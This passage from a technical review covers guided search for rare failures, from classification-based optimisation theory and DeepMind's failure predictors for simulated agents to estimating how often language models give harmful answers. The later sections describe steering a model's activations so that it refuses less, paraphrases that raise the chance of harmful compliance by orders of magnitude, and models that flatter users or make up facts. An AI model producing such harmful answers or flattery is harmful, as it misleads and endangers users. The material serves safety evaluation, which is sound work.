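4. Pick dimensions at random and fix them at the good input's values until only a few are free to vary.

The algorithm draws the next input uniformly from the box and builds a new random box for each draw. Errors that fall systematically on the target would raise θ, and the random cuts are meant to prevent this. The last step makes the flagged region small, which lowers γ. These reasons are sensible, but the paper's theorems take θ and γ as given and do not bound them for the boxes that RACOS builds.

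The theorem does not support the version of RACOS used in the experiments, which leaves only one dimension free. The "box" is then a line segment through the best input found so far. A line segment has no volume in a space of two or more dimensions, so by the paper's definitions it covers none of the target, and θ is 1 − ε, as for the classifier that flags nothing. In practice, RACOS copies the best input and changes one coordinate. Many small improvements of this kind can add up to a good solution, but the theorem does not account for them, because it bounds only the chance of hitting the target from a region of a given volume.

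It works well on the paper's tests. The researchers ran it on two standard functions, one smooth and one with many local minima, in 10 to 1,000 dimensions with 30 queries per dimension. As the dimension rose, its results worsened more slowly than those of three established optimisers. On a clustering problem with five datasets of 208 to 1,000 items, it had the best average on four, and no rival was significantly better on the fifth. A gradient-based method beat it on a classification task when the problem was close to convex. None of these comparisons includes random search, and all of them measure the score reached with a fixed budget, so they are weak evidence about how long it takes to find a rare failure.

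### Replacing θ with recall

*Sequential Classification-Based Optimization for Direct Policy Search* (Hu, Qian and Yu, 2017) adapts the method to problems where queries come one at a time, such as learning to hover a simulated helicopter. The algorithm reuses old results in each training batch. Han and colleagues found two faults in how the bound for this version uses θ.

A bad classifier can have a small θ. If it is wrong about every input, then θ = 0, because it does no worse on the target than elsewhere. Its error is 100%, so the numerator is zero, and the proof fails because it divides by the numerator. θ can also be large when the classifier is excellent. Suppose the good region covers 60% of inputs and the classifier flags exactly the target, which is one input in a million. Every guided draw succeeds, but the classifier is wrong about nearly all of the good region, so ε and θ are both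 about 0.6 and the bound is useless.

Han and colleagues therefore drop θ and use the share of the target that the flagged region covers, which is recall on failures. If recall is at least r in every round and the flagged region never exceeds size s, the number of queries is roughly

(1/p) ln(1/δ) / [(1 − λ) + λr/s].

The ratio r/s is the lift, so this is the elementary formula for guided search with some uniform draws mixed in. It requires the classifier to be accurate only about the target. The tester still faces the original difficulty, because nobody can measure recall on failures that nobody has found. Han and colleagues acknowledge that judging recall is nontrivial.

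Their own algorithm relies on a risky assumption about recall. It adds a box around the best input so far and shrinks it at random moments. In their 50-dimensional tests, 5,000 queries shrink each side to about 0.5% of its original length. On a function with many local minima and a true minimum of 0, the algorithm reached 8.8 on average, against 58.2 for the 2017 algorithm. They also used it to tune a 500-dimensional numerical prompt for RoBERTa, an older language model, with 8,000 calls. It improved faster than the 2017 algorithm on all four datasets, although a standard evolutionary method did better on three of them. The assumption helps when the best inputs lead towards the target. If the target is a separate region outside the box, guided draws can't reach it.

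### Lowering weights instead of deleting inputs

Hashimoto and colleagues object that the 2016 method makes the problem trivial by ruling out errors near the optimum. Taken literally, the objection is unfair, since a classifier with θ = 0.5 may miss half of the target. But they are right that the assumption supplies most of the answer, because a tester who already has a classifier with a fixed θ below 1 and a fixed γ at every threshold has little left to search for.

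Their alternative comes from cutting-plane methods, optimisation algorithms that discard a constant fraction of the remaining space at each step. Every input starts with the same weight. In each round the algorithm draws a batch with probabilities proportional to the weights, scores it and sets a threshold, typically the median score. It then trains a classifier to predict which inputs score worse than the threshold, and multiplies the weights of the inputs predicted to be worse by 1 − η. Because η is at most one half, the algorithm never removes an input completely.

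In *Parallel Architecture and Hyperparameter Search via Successive Halving and Classification* (Kumar, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), each classifier permanently discards about half of the remaining space, leaving about one part in 262,000 after the maximum of 18 classifiers. If each classifier had an independent 5% chance of rejecting the target, the target would have only about a 40% chance of surviving all 18. When tuning an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset, the method reached 71.7% accuracy in 1,600 trials, compared with 69.2% for random search in twice as many. But Kumar and colleagues were looking for a varied set of good settings, so losing one region mattered less than it would in a search for a single rare failure.

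With lowered weights, a wrongly rejected target can recover. Suppose one input in a million is the target, η is one half, and each round the classifier rejects half of the total weight. The total then falls by a quarter each round. The chance of drawing the target rises by a factor of 4/3 if the classifier keeps it and falls by a third if the classifier rejects it. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the chance reaches one in a thousand after 24 rounds, and a batch of 1,000 queries then hits the target once on average. This takes about 24,000 queries, compared with a million for random testing.

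Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper gives the number of mistakes the search can tolerate. Here γ is the smallest share of the weight that the classifier rejects in any round (the 2016 paper uses the same letter for a different quantity). If the classifier wrongly rejects the target in fewer than a share γ/2 of the rounds, and η is small enough, the search converges linearly, which in optimisation means that the chance of drawing the target grows by a constant factor per round, averaged over the mistakes. With a median threshold, γ is about one half, so the theorem allows mistakes in just under a quarter of the rounds.

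The update rule gives a simpler bound that is twice as generous. After T rounds, M of them with a mistake about the target, the chance of drawing it is at least

p(1 − η)^M / (1 − ηγ)^T.

For small η, this grows as long as M is less than γT, because the target's share of the weight increases whenever the classifier rejects it less often than it rejects the average unit of weight.

The result therefore depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are scattered or persistent. In the example above, if the classifier rejects a target in 10 of 40 rounds, the target still becomes almost 100 times more likely to be drawn. If it rejects the target in 20 consecutive rounds, the probability of drawing it falls from one in a million to about one in 3 billion. More rounds make such a blind spot worse. Mistakes about the target may well repeat, because every classifier in the sequence learns from data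 that the earlier ones selected.

### Rejecting only what every consistent classifier rejects

To avoid blind spots, Hashimoto and colleagues use selective classification, which lets a classifier abstain. They consider every classifier in the chosen family that fits all the training examples. The search lowers an input's weight only if all of these classifiers label it bad. If the classifiers disagree, the search leaves the weight unchanged.

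Suppose the good region is an unknown interval on a line, the training data include good points at 0.4 and 0.6, and the nearest bad points are at 0.3 and 0.75. Every interval that fits the data lies between 0.3 and 0.75, so the selective classifier keeps everything between those two points and rejects the rest. If all the training points are bad, a short interval could lie in any of the gaps between them. The selective classifier then rejects none of the gaps, and the search continues as random testing. An ordinary learner trained on the same data could return a classifier that flags nothing, and the search would then miss the target.

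If the true good region belongs to the family, it is one of the candidates that must agree, so the search never lowers the weight of a good input. The target lies inside the good region until the last rounds, and M is zero. Selective classification reverses the one-sided error of the 2014 theorem. It rules out false negatives but flags a larger region.

If the candidates disagree about too many inputs, the search rejects hardly any. The disagreement coefficient, Δ, measures this disagreement. It is defined using the classifiers in the family that differ from the true one on at most a share r of inputs. Δ is the share of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers disagree, divided by r, for whichever r makes the ratio largest. If every candidate's error is below ε after training, the selective classifier is undecided on at most a share Δε of the inputs.

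For a single boundary on a line, the classifiers within r of the truth have boundaries at most r to either side, so the inputs on which they disagree have total size 2r and Δ is 2. For an interval that covers a small share w of the line, Δ is about 1/w. A tiny interval anywhere else differs from the true one on little more than w of the inputs, so the candidates disagree about the whole line. In the worst case Δ is as large as the number of inputs, for example when the family contains, for each input, a classifier that differs from the true one only on that input. The family would have to contain all of these if failures followed no pattern.

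The training data needed in each round grow in proportion to Δ. Keeping the undecided region to at most a quarter of the weight requires the candidates' error to be below 1/(4Δ), which takes roughly 4Δd examples, where d is the VC dimension. With d = 10 and Δ = 10, that is 400 examples per round before constants and logarithms. With Δ = one million, it is 40 million, far more than random testing would need to find a one-in-a-million failure. Median thresholds help keep Δ small because the good region always holds about half of the current weight, and an interval with half the weight has a Δ of about 4, however small it is in the original distribution.

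For linear separators on inputs from a log-concave distribution (a class that includes the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on a convex shape), Δ grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions, times a logarithm. For minimising a linear function over a convex region, the paper proves linear convergence with batches that grow as the number of dimensions to the power 3/2, again times a logarithm. In 100 dimensions, that is on the order of 1,000 queries per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

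The answer to the "trivial" objection is therefore a classifier that learns to be right about the target instead of being assumed right. The guarantee still depends on the classifier family containing the true good region. The paper extends it to families that do not, but only if the family's best classifier is right about the optimum. This condition brings back a mild form of the assumption that Hashimoto and colleagues criticised.

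### The bootstrap version and its results

Checking whether all the candidates agree about an input can mean training two classifiers, one with the input labelled good and one with it labelled bad, which is usually too slow. Hashimoto and colleagues approximate this check with the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits a model on randomly reweighted data to see how much the result varies. Their search rejects an input only if all the refitted classifiers reject it. They prove that, for linear classifiers under regularity conditions, about 60 refits are enough to keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a given good input below 5%. The refits must be spread more widely than the data alone would suggest, which multiplies the bound on undecided inputs by the number of dimensions.

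Most of the experiments use a looser rule that the proof does not cover. The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on random subsets of the data, and it decides when 75% of the trees agree. In one set of tests, the search looked for the eight-base DNA sequence that binds most strongly to a given protein. It could measure 100 of the 65,536 possible sequences in each of ten rounds, about 1.5% in total. On 20 randomly chosen proteins, it found stronger binding than every rival method on 16 and tied with Bayesian optimisation on two more. The rivals included random search with twice as many measurements. In a test on aircraft wing sections, with 30 simulations per round, the search consistently reached the best design within five rounds.

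On the DNA data, a search guided by a single logistic regression classifier also developed a blind spot. It kept pace at first with a search guided by several classifiers, then got stuck on a worse sequence as its errors accumulated. The classifier family mattered too. On a linear function in 300 dimensions, linear classifiers did far better than the rival methods, while random forests only matched the best rival.

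Hashimoto and colleagues leave three problems open. The first is whether ordinary classifiers, trained simply to minimise error, could replace the selective ones that the proof needs. The second is that drawing inputs in proportion to their weights is hard in a large space. For DNA they could list all the sequences and store a weight for each, but in continuous spaces they made small random changes to earlier inputs and corrected for the bias by importance sampling. The third is how the method should handle batches with fewer inputs than the space has dimensions.

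The method does not need numerical scores because the threshold only splits each batch into better and worse inputs. A judge only needs to say which of two results is worse. With at least ten comparisons per input, the search did about as well as with exact scores, but with five it did substantially worse.

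## DeepMind's failure predictor for driving and humanoid agents

Uesato and colleagues trained their classifier on the failures of weaker agents, whereas the searches in the previous two sections use near misses. Their 2018 study is the clearest early experiment on guided failure search, because it compares guided and random testing on failures that random testing can take 100,000 runs to find. The study tested simulated agents that had learned to drive a car or control a humanoid robot through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which rewards shape behaviour.

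### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In both tasks, a query is one episode. The simulator sets a starting condition, such as the robot's initial pose, and the agent acts until the episode ends. The result is binary, recording only whether the car crashed or the robot fell. Predicting failure takes so much less compute than running an episode that a tester can score thousands of starting conditions for every episode run.

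A finished agent rarely fails, so its own episodes give a predictor almost nothing to learn from. But the same agent failed much more often earlier in its training, and training had already produced those episodes. Uesato and colleagues used them to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from a given starting condition. They assumed that the final version's occasional failures would occur under the same conditions that often made the weaker versions fail.

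The weaker agents fail in situations that the final agent can handle, so they supply plenty of failures to learn from. The loose thresholds in the algorithm that Yu and Qian analysed serve the same purpose.

To search for a failure, the tester draws a pool of starting conditions at random, scores each one with the predictor, and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new pool and tries again. The pools contained 1,000 conditions for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

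Even a perfect predictor choosing from a pool of n conditions can make an episode at most n times as likely to fail, because the pool has only n chances of including a dangerous condition. A larger pool raises this limit without using more episodes, but it also makes the search depend more on the predictor's most extreme scores. A few harmless conditions whose risk the predictor badly overestimates can then be chosen instead of the dangerous ones.

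### How much faster the search was

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Speedup in wall-clock time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |
| Gain when estimating the failure rate | 14 times | 34 times |

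If each episode fails independently at a constant rate, the medians for random testing imply failure rates of about one in 1,400 for driving and one in 160,000 for the humanoid. Episodes the predictor chose failed about once in eight for driving and once in 48 for the humanoid. With a pool of 10,000, a perfect predictor could have reached a failure rate of at most about one in 16 for the humanoid, so the real one achieved roughly a third of the maximum.

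The speedup in wall-clock time is much smaller than the reduction in episodes because the tester also has to train the predictor and score the pools. Training takes the same time however rare the failure is, so it reduces the speedup less when random testing would take longer. A 61-fold speedup still cuts a day of testing to about 24 minutes. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, DeepMind's summary for a general audience, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe failures found in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or been missed altogether. They warn that passing a weak test gives a model's developers a false sense of security.

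The humanoid agent trained for roughly 300,000 episodes. If it failed at a rate of one in 160,000 episodes, a tester who ran another 300,000 at random would still have about a 15% chance of seeing no failure. Uesato and colleagues likewise found that evaluating an agent sometimes took more computation than training it.

### Who pays for the labels

The humanoid result appears to exceed the limit implied by the square-root trade-off derived from the 2014 theorem. That trade-off would limit the saving to a factor of about √110,000, or 330, but the search saved nearly ten times as much. The driving result also exceeds its limit of √1,000, or about 32.

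The figure of 33 episodes leaves out the queries used to train the classifier, which the trade-off includes. The humanoid predictor learned from the roughly 300,000 episodes of the agent's training. If the tester had to run those episodes just to train the predictor, finding a failure through guided search would take about 300,000 episodes in total, nearly three times as many as random testing.

If the tester has the training log, though, it is fair to leave these episodes out, because the developer had to run them anyway to produce the agent. The tester can also reuse the predictor to find more failures. At a failure rate of one in 160,000, random testing takes about 320,000 episodes on average to find two failures, so a tester who had to run all the training episodes would have used roughly as many as random testing by the second failure. This comparison assumes that the tester wants more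 failures even if they are similar to the first.

The experiment therefore shows that a tester who already has data about weaker agents can find a failure in a stronger one with thousands of times fewer test runs. It doesn't show that a tester who starts with no data can do the same.

### Why estimating the failure rate gained less

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor with importance sampling to estimate how often the agents fail. The gains were 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, much smaller than the gains in search.

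A search needs to find only one failure, but an estimate of the failure rate has to account for every kind, including those the predictor rates as unlikely. Suppose a robot falls in one episode in 100,000. Half of the falls are slips, which the predictor detects, and half are trips, which it doesn't. Guided sampling makes slips 1,000 times more common and trips ten times rarer. To correct for this, the estimate counts each slip as one thousandth of a failure and each trip as ten failures.

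In 10,000 guided episodes, the tester sees about 50 slips and, most likely, no trips. The estimate is then one fall in 200,000 episodes, half the true rate. In about one in 200 such tests, a single trip occurs and counts as ten failures, which raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests equals the true rate, but almost every individual test gives the wrong answer. The same predictor would work well for a tester who only wanted to find any failure, because it produces a slip about every 200 episodes.

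Even with a perfect predictor, estimating the failure rate also requires choosing episodes differently from searching for failures. The search rule picks the condition with the highest risk. The variance of the estimate is lowest when the tester draws each condition in proportion to its usual probability times the square root of its chance of failing. If one condition always fails and an equally common one fails once in 10,000 runs, the tester draws the second 1/100 as often as the first. The tester has to keep sampling low-risk conditions because they can account for much of the failure rate if they are common enough.

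### When the final agent fails differently

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that all these gains depend on the final agent failing in ways related to the weaker agents' failures. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found this assumption plausible but pointed out that a new skill can bring new ways to fail. If an agent learns to start a car late in training, situations where it has access to one become much more dangerous, but a predictor trained on earlier episodes would still rate them as harmless.

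Uesato and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that replays the starting conditions under which earlier versions of an agent failed. For one humanoid agent, replaying them produced no failures because the final version had learned to cope with those conditions. To find its failures, a tester needed a predictor that could generalise from the recorded conditions to new ones.

Later experiments on other simulated agents had more mixed results. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) compared random testing with the DeepMind search rule on agents for parking, driving and humanoid walking. Each method chose 100 starting conditions in each of ten runs. Random testing found about one failure per 100 conditions in each task. The DeepMind rule found 13 in parking and five in driving, but only about one for the humanoid.

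The humanoid predictor had looked like the best of the three. On held-out episodes from the training log, 62% of the conditions it flagged were failures, and it caught 48% of all failures. The corresponding figures were 24% and 17% for the parking predictor and 25% and 12% for the driving predictor. But the held-out episodes recorded the agent's failures during training, so these figures are weak evidence of how many of the final agent's failures the predictors would catch. The researchers also counted a humanoid or driving condition as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs, which excludes conditions that cause occasional falls.

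Very weak agents are a poor guide too. At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random and fails whatever the starting condition, so its failures don't show which conditions are hard. Biagiola and Tonella got their best predictors by discarding the first 50% of the training log for parking, 30% for driving and 10% for the humanoid. Discarding more of the log leaves failures that are more relevant to the final agent, but fewer of them to learn from.

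In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated training records become by rerunning the final agents under thousands of recorded conditions. Only 2% of the verdicts changed for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for driving. These percentages are low because most of the records are passes. Recorded failures changed much more often, with the final agent passing about 60% of them in parking and humanoid control, and 38% in driving. About 30% of the final agent's failures in parking, 44% in driving and 57% in humanoid control occurred under conditions recorded as passes. Chance explains some of these changes, because the driving and humanoid simulators are random and the researchers ran each condition only once.

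Even imperfect records can guide a search. Xu and colleagues drew 3,000 conditions, ranked them with the kind of classifier Biagiola and Tonella used, and ran the top 50. This found an average of 2.0 new failures in parking, 11.6 in humanoid control and 4.2 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one each in parking and driving, and at most four in humanoid control. Replay found none, because the researchers counted a failure as new only if it was not already in the training log.

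Another predictor improved on the classifier by using more of the training log. It learns from every step of the recorded episodes, simulates how a new episode would unfold, and estimates whether it would end in failure. Averaging ten such predictors raised the number of new failures in the top 50 to 6.6 in parking, 21.5 in humanoid control and 12.2 in driving. Failures occurred in 1% to 13% of conditions in these experiments, far more often than in DeepMind's, which limits the lift to about 100. The experiments are good evidence that failures carry over from weaker agents to stronger ones, but they cannot confirm a gain of 3,100 times.

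### Running random testing in parallel

A tester can't check in advance whether the final agent's failures resemble the earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running random testing in parallel with the guided search and stopping when either finds a failure. If each gets half of the episodes, the combination takes at most twice as many as random testing alone, however bad the predictor is. For the humanoid agent, random testing alone took a median of 110,000 episodes to find a failure, so the combination would take 220,000 with a useless predictor. With the predictor they had, adding random testing would raise the guided search's median from 33 episodes to about 66.

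Uniform draws give the same protection in the search that Yu and Qian analysed. This protection is worthwhile when the expected gain is a factor of thousands, but not when it is only a factor of two or three. The limit covers only episodes, not the time spent training a predictor that turns out to be useless.

Taking half of the draws from the original distribution also makes estimates of the failure rate more stable, because no failure can then count as more than two. In the example of slips and trips, a single trip could no longer make the estimate a hundred times too high. But trips would still occur at only about half their usual rate, so the tester would need about twice as many episodes as in random testing to see the same number of them.

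### Why a binary signal defeats other search methods

Most established methods for finding rare events need no weaker agents, but Uesato and colleagues argue that those relying on a graded signal break down when each episode only passes or fails. The cross-entropy method, for instance, runs a batch of random inputs, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats. If the score measures how close the robot came to falling, each batch comes closer to a fall than the last. With a binary verdict and a failure rate of one in 160,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 99.4% chance of containing only passes. All the inputs then get the same score, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. It would need about 160 batches on average to see its first failure, the same as random testing.

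Weaker agents avoid this problem because their failures give a graded measure of how dangerous a condition is, rather than a binary one. A condition that still defeats the agent near the end of its training is more dangerous than one that defeats only the earliest versions, and the predictor can learn this difference even if the final agent has never failed during testing.

When a task provides a graded signal, a search can use it directly. Kohli and colleagues describe a second DeepMind method, which changes the environment step by step to minimise the agent's expected reward. This method found surprisingly simple mazes in which navigation agents completely failed to reach the goal, even though they matched human performance on average.

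Biagiola and Tonella tested how much a graded signal helps when the training log contains few failures. They made the training tasks easier, which left only 17 usable failures for parking and 13 for driving, although the humanoid log still had 318. They compared a classifier trained on pass-or-fail labels with a predictor trained on a graded measure of how close each episode came to failure. The measure for driving was the car's distance from the centre of the track, and for the humanoid it was how close the robot's height came to the limits that define a fall. With the same search method, the graded predictor led to ten failures per 100 conditions in driving and 12 in humanoid control, compared with three in each for the classifier.

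In parking, both versions found three. The graded measure there was episode length, on the reasoning that an agent takes longer when it struggles to park. This measure can miss a car that hits another vehicle early, which suggests that a graded signal helps only if it tracks the failure the tester is looking for.

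## Estimating rare harmful answers by sampling from a less safe model

The searches so far look for rare inputs. A language model can also fail rarely on an ordinary input that the tester already has, because it samples each token from a probability distribution and so can answer the same prompt differently each time. For example, it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A prompt's harm probability is the chance that one answer to it is harmful, and a model's failure rate is the average harm probability over the prompts it receives.

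Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testers miss by running each prompt once. They gave five open models 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The prompts had no added wording designed to bypass the models' safety training. For each prompt, they compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

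| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer in the single run | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of runs can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 runs per prompt, and to more prompts after that.

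The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, a small language model trained to score answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of prompts would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes, so their figures are best read as rates of flagged answers.

### Reweighting a substitute's answers

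Running each of 313 prompts ten thousand times produces more than 3 million answers per model. Importance sampling requires fewer answers because it draws them from a substitute model that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x to a prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers that answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability is the sum over all possible answers:

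H = Σ P(x) h(x).

If Q(x) is the probability that the substitute gives the same answer, multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

H = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The tester estimates the tested model's probability of giving a harmful answer by drawing k answers from the substitute, giving each harmful one a weight of P(x)/Q(x), and dividing the total weight by k. The tester can calculate every weight because an answer's exact probability under either model is the product of its token probabilities, which both models provide. The estimate is unbiased if the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

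Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with plain instructions in 2 of every 100,000 answers and with a story that contains the instructions in another 8, so its harm probability is one in 10,000. A less safe substitute model gives plain instructions 10% of the time and such stories 40% of the time. Both kinds are 5,000 times more common in the substitute, so each of its harmful answers counts as 1/5,000. In 500 answers from the substitute, the tester sees about 250 harmful ones and estimates the original model's harm probability as 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Testing the original model directly would take 5 million answers to reach the same precision, and 500 of its answers would have a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

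Now suppose the substitute never tells stories and gives plain instructions in half of its answers. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/25,000, and the estimate is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. Drawing more answers doesn't correct the estimate. The tester can't detect the error from the data either, because harmful answers are plentiful, their weights are equal and the standard error is still 4.5%.

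A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. But if the substitute produced such stories only once in 100,000 answers, 99.5% of samples of 500 answers would contain none and give the same low estimate. Most samples in the earlier robot example likewise contained no trips.

The example with equal weights is also unrealistically efficient. According to a formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the squared relative error of the estimate is

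(1/k) × (1 − r + D)/r,

where r is the substitute's own harm probability and D is the variance of the weights among harmful answers, divided by the square of their mean. D is zero when the substitute makes all harmful answers more common by the same factor. At a harm probability of one in 10,000 and r = 0.5, equal weights save a factor of 10,000 over random testing. If the saving is only 20, D is about 250, which means that a few answers carry most of the estimate.

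### A saving of 10 to 20 times

Angell and colleagues make the substitute from the tested model by shifting its internal activity as it writes so that it refuses less often. A larger shift produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the tested model's, so the weights become more uneven. To limit this, the researchers can blend the substitute's token probabilities with the tested model's, or have the substitute write only the opening of the answer and the tested model finish it. After the handover, both models give each token the same probability, so only the opening affects the weight. The researchers choose the strength of the shift, the blend and the handover point in a trial on a tenth of the prompts, then use the same settings for every prompt.

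Estimates from 1,000 answers per prompt by the substitute model generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the tested model. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than random testing, and 500 answers were enough to estimate harm probabilities of about one in 10,000.

The evidence is strongest for harm probabilities of one in a thousand and above. At one in 10,000, the reference value rests on a single harmful answer among 10,000, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The comparison also excludes prompts with no harmful answers among the 10,000, so it cannot confirm the method's smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

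The method also works for prompts that do not ask for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or made up facts, with 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as random testing at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. They chose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt triggers these faults too rarely to check the estimates by brute force.

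### Rewording a prompt

Because these estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could compare many versions of the same request. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 StrongREJECT prompts in 25 ordinary ways, as different users might phrase them. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, it was about one in a million for Phi-4 and one in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B. The most harmful rewording raised these probabilities to 19% and 28%, respectively.

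These are extreme cases, since the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but random testing confirmed that the effect is large. On a subset of 100 prompts, with 100 answers to each version, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original prompts and 61% of their worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of the change may come from altered meaning. In one prompt, the user wants to trick a shop into a refund by disputing a card charge. In Grok-3's paraphrase, the user doesn't mention a trick and asks how to proceed legally. Most paraphrases stayed closer to the original, though, so a tester can't assume that a prompt's harm probability also applies to its paraphrases.

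Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the risk for a whole population of prompts. If a share F of prompts has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the remaining 70%.

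This was an easy test, because they split the rewordings at random. With 25 versions of each request, nearly every request appeared on both sides of the split, so the result shows that the forecast works for new wordings of the same requests, but not whether it works for new requests. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a small group of high-risk prompts is usually absent from the evaluation set but appears about three times at deployment scale. A forecast based only on the evaluation prompts can't account for that group.

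### Weighted ensemble sampling

A tester can avoid a misleading substitute model by drawing every token from the tested model and spending more effort on answers that start badly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method from physics simulations. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

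Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, and one in 20 such answers becomes harmful. Random testing would produce half a harmful answer on average. If the method replaces the 1,000 answers with 500 copies from the dangerous group and 500 from the rest, it would produce 25 on average. Each copy from the dangerous group has a weight of 0.01/500, so 25 harmful answers give the correct estimate of one in 2,000. They contain less information than 25 independent answers, because they come from at most ten of the original unfinished answers.

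The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Early in an answer, Liu and colleagues group by the model's internal representations, which can indicate where the answer is heading before the text does. Later, they group by the judge's score for the text so far.

Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 answers. Each of 40 estimates used 14,336 answers. The best grouping was as precise as random testing with 2.2 times as many answers. The equivalent figure was 0.38 for grouping by the judge's score alone and 0.18 for random grouping, so both did worse than random testing. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the true rate. They also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this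 prompt. The spread of its estimates implies a figure of about 0.6, far below the saving of 10 to 20 times on StrongREJECT.

On three StrongREJECT prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per estimate, the weighted ensemble came closer to the reference values than Angell and colleagues' method. Its average errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129%. But the harm probabilities were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, high enough that random testing would have worked too. For the two more common harms, the weighted-ensemble estimates varied about as much as random testing estimates would, or slightly more. They varied clearly less only for the rarest harm, and that comparison is based on five runs.

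The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another story-writing experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the answers they already had. The change made toxic stories about seven times more common. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because its substitute had been tuned to the narrower definition. The weighted ensemble's error under the wider definition was 1–2% when it used internal signals. Those signals require access to the model's internals, but a tester without that access can still group answers by the judge's score.

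### Logit path extrapolation

Logit path extrapolation mixes the tested model with a less safe version, measures how often different mixtures fail, and extrapolates the trend to the tested model, without reweighting anything. At each token, it takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, the scores that they turn into token probabilities. Suppose the mixture gives harmful answers 10% of the time when the tested model has 50% of the weight, and 1% of the time when it has 60%. If the harm probability keeps falling tenfold with every further ten percentage points, the tested model's own harm probability is one in a million.

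The developers tried this on Qwen 3 4B with prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. They selected prompts to which the model gave no harmful answer in 100 runs and tried to predict which would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs. Their forecasts ranked the prompts as well as random testing did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling. The 30-fold figure reflects how well the method distinguishes riskier prompts from safer ones, not how accurately it estimates their harm probabilities. The importance sampling they compared against drew directly from the less safe version, without the blending and handover that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

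The projection depends on the logarithm of the harm probability falling linearly. The developers observed this when fewer than half of the answers were harmful, but they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

A published objection is that the less safe version may usually word the same harm differently. Suppose the tested model calls the user a buffoon once in 100,000 answers and a numbskull once in a million, while the less safe version says "numbskull" very often and "buffoon" almost never. Adding more of the less safe version makes only "numbskull" more common. Extending the trend back to the tested model then gives an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate of insults is 11 times higher. As with the missing stories in the earlier example, the tester sees many failures but not the kind the tested model usually produces. The objector suggested limiting how much more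 likely any token can be in the mixture than in the tested model, which would stop one wording from displacing the others. Nobody has yet shown that the straight-line pattern would survive this change.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

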